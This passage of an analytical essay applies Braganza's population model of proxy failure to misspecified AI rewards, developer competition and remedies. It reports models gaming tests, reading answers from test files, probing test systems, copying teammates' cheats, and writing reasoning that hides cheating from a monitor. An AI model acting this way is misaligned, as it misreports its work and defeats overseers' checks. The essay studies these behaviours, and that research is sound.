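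John and colleagues replied that rules of thumb do not fit their definition of a proxy either, though they agreed that shared goals are valuable where they exist. They could have given a stronger answer from Braganza's model. In its simplified version, selection holds practices halfway between proxy and goal even if agents care only about the goal. Shared goals help, but they do not remove the pressure toward the proxy as long as it determines who stays.

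The ecologist Peter Nonacs disputed two of the biological examples. A peahen who mates with a large-tailed male may have less healthy sons, but other peahens will find those sons attractive, so she will have more grandchildren. If grandchildren are her true goal, the tail is an accurate proxy. Nonacs argued similarly that a newborn marsupial gains nothing from reaching a teat if its overgrown forearms kill it before it can reproduce, so selection should find the best compromise for both mother and young.

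John and colleagues answered that there is no single correct goal. They said that one can always describe a system by a goal for which the proxy does not fail, but that a population of peafowl that avoided the contest over tails would waste less energy and be fitter on average. They also replied that a newborn marsupial has to win the race before it can become a mother. The reply about newborns is persuasive, but the one about goals creates a problem, because if observers may choose the goal, they can find proxy failure almost anywhere. This matters more for peahens, whose goal a biologist has to supply, than for the rat bounty, whose purpose the officials had stated.

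*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, the response to the commentaries by Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), says the commentaries confirmed that the various cases reflect the same core phenomenon. This goes too far, because several of the commentators' new examples concerned measures that had been poor from the start. To accommodate them, the response had to distinguish "open" proxy failure, where the proxy is inadequate for reasons unrelated to optimisation, from "closed" proxy failure, the original subject, where the proxy gets worse because people optimise it.

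The distinction affects whether it makes sense to rely more on a flawed proxy. One commentator objected that quotas for women in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. The authors replied that this is a reason to use quotas more widely, whereas relying more heavily on a proxy that is deteriorating under pressure tends to make things worse. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of how well the proxy tracked the goal before it became a target, and few of the examples on either side include it.

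## What does the population view add to the study of misspecified AI rewards, and where does it fail?

Braganza's 2022 paper already compares his theory with AI, mainly to learn about society. In this comparison, the proxy corresponds to an AI system's objective function, and competition corresponds to optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process pushes up the system's score. Braganza also matched the proxy with the objective function in his later interview.

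Braganza finds social versions of three standard problems in AI safety. Reward hacking corresponds to people gaming a measure, and is the only one of the three that his simulation covers. Negative side effects are harms unrelated to the intended goal, such as a factory's pollution, and he would represent them as extra dimensions alongside the proxy and goal axes. Scalable oversight concerns the resources needed to check quality. A journal could make its decisions more informative by adding reviewers or having every experiment repeated, but at some point the extra information is no longer worth the effort.

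Braganza considers AI a useful model of society because AI's mechanisms are, at least in principle, written down. Researchers can rerun a training process that went wrong, which they can't do with fifty years of academic publishing.

Few AI safety authors appear to have built on his model in return, although they often use social examples. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) retells the story of the Hanoi rats to explain why AI systems exploit their rewards. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) argues that AI systems trained on human ratings may hide their failures to look better, as some institutions do. For example, a model may learn to hide its ignorance if raters give an honest "I don't know" the same low score as a wrong answer. These arguments require only a bad measure and something that optimises it, not a population of competitors.

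### One training run

Language models mostly learn through gradient updates. In reward training, the model produces an answer, the reward function scores it, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The evolution phase of Braganza's model has no counterpart here, because training updates the same model throughout, with no competing models that drop out and no successors that inherit its behavior. *Scheming AIs* (2023) reports a similar difficulty with comparing training to human evolution, and lists cultural accumulation, which Braganza's theory depends on, among the factors that confuse the comparison.

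The following table extends Braganza's comparison part by part. The treatment of rewards as proxies is his, but the other matches are an interpretation.

| Braganza's model | One training run | Competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The reward | Benchmark ranks, users, sales |
| Practice | The model's learned behaviour | Methods of building and training models |
| Removal and inheritance | None; updates change one model | Some developers fail, others copy the successful ones |
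| Competition (c) | No rivals; the nearest equivalent is how far the designer pushes the reward | The share of developers who fall short |
| Intrinsic incentive (g) | Nothing automatic | Developers' own concern for good models |
| Who can repair the proxy | The designer | Benchmark makers, customers and governments |

In Braganza's terms, a model in training resembles an agent who can choose her practice but does not care about the goal. For a given effort, her reward is proportional to cos(θ), so it keeps growing as θ falls to 0°. In his simulation, the agents' own motivation stopped θ from falling all the way, but this agent has no such motivation to stop it.

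To limit how far training pushes a model towards the proxy, designers often penalise it for drifting from its starting behaviour, which it learned largely from human writing. Suppose γ is 45°, the starting behaviour lies at 30°, and the penalty pulls towards it as strongly as the reward pulls towards the proxy. Training then ends at 15° instead of at the proxy's 0°. But the penalty only keeps the model near its starting behaviour, so it helps little if that behaviour was already poor.

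Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested such a penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a classic controlled experiment on this problem. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the true goal. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against these proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the true score first rose and then fell. With the penalty, the language model reached higher proxy scores for the same amount of drift, but its true score did not measurably improve.

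They saw the same rise and fall with reinforcement learning, which updates a single model, and with best-of-n sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers. Neither involves inheritance between competitors. Proxy failure in AI therefore doesn't require a population, and anyone trying to fix a single training run mostly doesn't need Braganza's evolution phase.

Braganza's model also assumes that agents know the proxy and pursue it accurately, which may not hold in AI training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that an AI system may not adopt the objective its developer specified, so even a perfect reward would not guarantee the intended behaviour.

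### Where training does involve selection

Some methods come closer to Braganza's picture. Best-of-n sampling is a single round of selection that discards the losing answers. If the developer then trains the model on the winning answers and repeats the procedure, whatever helped those answers win carries over to the next round.

Other methods score each answer relative to other answers to the same question. One common version subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a programming problem with a faulty test, and only the one that cheats passes. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the cheat's relative score is about +2.6 and each honest solution's is about −0.4. If four of the eight cheat and pass, each cheat scores only +1. Training therefore reinforces an individual cheat most strongly while cheating is still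 rare.

All eight solutions come from the same model, so this only resembles competition for rank. There are no separate competitors who could become discouraged or lose their place, and those effects are most of what makes Braganza's simulation interesting.

Evolutionary training is the closest match in AI to the population view. The developer keeps a population of models or programs, removes the worst and makes slightly altered copies of the best. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which standards fall to the minimum, is a better guide to this procedure than Braganza's, because nothing in the procedure values the goal for its own sake.

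### How often current models cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the test system. Cheating inflated individual models' results up to fivefold. Earlier audits had reported far less cheating; one by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

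Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, shows how much models differ in reward hacking. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

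Selection requires variation, and cheating rates in these figures vary widely, even among models from one company. But the figures do not show that cheating helps a model succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, and both are among the most successful AI companies, so a developer evidently does not need a high cheating rate to do well. Determining whether selection favors or disfavors cheating would require tracking cheating rates and market shares over several years.

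### Cheats that spread between agents

AI agents can also pick up cheats from one another after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

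Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no label to show whether it had passed. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Braganza had suggested extending his own model in a similar way, so that practices spread directly between neighbours, and he expected local norms to emerge or collapse as a result.

These experiments contain only half of his evolutionary mechanism, since no agent lost its place or gained successors because of its score. The habit also ended when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat. It cheated in 39% of cases, compared with 32% without that history. Inheritance could last longer if developers trained new models on earlier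 agents' work that a faulty check had accepted.

Some models copied the cheating of others, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A ranking by that test would have put it at the bottom. This matches a result in Braganza's simulations, where agents who care about the goal can score lower on the proxy if γ is above 90°. An observer who trusts the proxy will then think that their motivation does harm.

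### Developers as competitors

Braganza's model fits AI developers better than it fits the systems they train. Developers compete for users and investment, some drop out, and the rest copy methods that seem to work. The people involved can also care about the goal, so *g* has a plausible meaning here.

Kouremetis's averages illustrate how developers could become locked into tolerating cheating. Suppose one developer stopped an average model from cheating, and the model solved no additional tasks honestly. Its pass rate would drop from 41.5% to 26.1% while its rivals' rates stayed the same, so it would look much worse to customers who compare pass rates. If all developers stopped the cheating together, an average developer would lose nothing relative to the others. Each developer may therefore want honest models but hesitate to be the first to stop the cheating.

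Braganza adds that competition can make the corrupt option look like the ethical one. A company's director is responsible for employees and shareholders, who would suffer immediately and certainly if the company fell behind, while the harm to society is usually distant and uncertain. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a release could make the same argument.

Competition can distort a ranking even if no model cheats. A developer may test ten equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best result. If random errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. Rivals who test only one version will fall behind, so they have a reason to do the same.

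How much the market corrects misspecified rewards depends on what customers can see. The threat of bankruptcy limits proxy failure inside a company, but Braganza points out that efficient companies can still compete within a corrupted market. A developer whose model writes code that visibly fails will lose customers, so it has a strong reason to fix the model's rewards. It has less reason to fix behaviour that customers cannot detect or that harms people who aren't its customers.

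The findings of Vaid, Kouremetis and Gray Swan show that some of the conditions necessary for developers to be locked in exist, such as a measure that cheating can inflate. They do not show that developers are locked in, because neither Vaid nor Kouremetis studied how developers respond to one another, and Gray Swan's figures cover only one point in time.

### Is a good enough proxy enough?

AI safety researchers already had an account of corruption without intent in a single system, though it is often presented as the main lesson of the population view. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that a powerful agent that neutrally optimises a proxy will seek out the places where the proxy overstates true value, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone. Braganza adds an explanation of why developers may fail to fix a problem that they all recognise, and identifies competitive pressure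 as something that others could reduce.

One objection is that the problem may not be serious enough to need fixing. Pessimism about misspecified rewards often relies on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which an AI system divides limited resources among several things people value, but its proxy leaves some of them out. The system takes resources away from whatever the proxy omits, and true utility eventually falls. The model assumes the trade-off, because improving anything in it uses up resources. Neth criticises the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to derive the fall, and argues that two other conditions capture proxy failure better.

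The things people value are often correlated. For example, code that passes a broad set of tests is usually more useful than code that fails them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a reward counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the wrong order, so hackability does not establish that the behaviour a model learns will be harmful.

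Braganza's geometry partly supports the optimists. At γ = 45°, work aimed purely at the proxy still yields 71% of the goal value that the same effort would produce if aimed at the goal. A system that accomplishes twice as much while serving only the proxy therefore produces more goal value (1.41) than a weaker system with perfect aim (1).

This stops being reassuring if the angle grows as systems become more capable. A stronger system can find more ways to earn a reward, including ways its designer never considered, and Braganza expects measures to be easier to corrupt in more complex settings. But his simulation keeps γ fixed during each run, so it cannot show whether proxies improve faster than systems learn to exploit them. This seems to be the main disagreement between optimists and pessimists, and the answer may well differ between code, which a developer can test, and advice, whose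 effects may take years to appear.

### Which remedies carry over

Improving the proxy carries over best to AI, because a developer can change a reward without its rivals' agreement. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns that people tend to choose data that are easy to collect over data that matter, and gives the h-index, a citation score for scientists, as an example. Automatic tests are tempting as a reward for code because their results are also easy to collect.

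But a repair can become the next target. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. After the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it overall from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

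Rejecting cheats also did not reliably prevent cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

Reducing the pressure works differently in AI training than in Braganza's simulation, where weaker competition delays the corruption of practices but leads to the same final state. The designer of a training run can stop it before the true score starts to fall, provided there is some independent way to measure that score. Among developers, his remedy is still limited, because no single company can reduce the competition it faces. Customers could reduce it by giving less weight to small differences in rank, and governments could set requirements that apply to everyone.

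Strengthening intrinsic motivation is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI. Braganza's agents have a fixed *g* that selection cannot remove. A model that behaves as though it cares about the goal learned to do so in training, and further training on a bad reward could undo this. Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour suggests that developers can instil something that works like *g*, at least on programming problems with a faulty test. Honest agents can also influence others. In Vaid's networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

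Braganza also warns that AI may intensify the pursuit of measures that society already uses. He cites Salvador Pueyo, who argued that powerful AI systems working for profit would probably worsen environmental destruction. An AI system may also lack the moral limits and intuitive grasp of a goal that restrain people from pursuing a measure at the goal's expense. Without supervision by people who understand the goal, society might not notice the damage.

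His simulation makes this warning more specific, because only the agents' concern for the goal stopped the slide there. A hospital that replaces its administrators with a system trained to maximise revenue could lose that restraint. Even if the administrators were also under pressure to raise revenue, some of them would have refused to bill for a treatment that a patient did not need.
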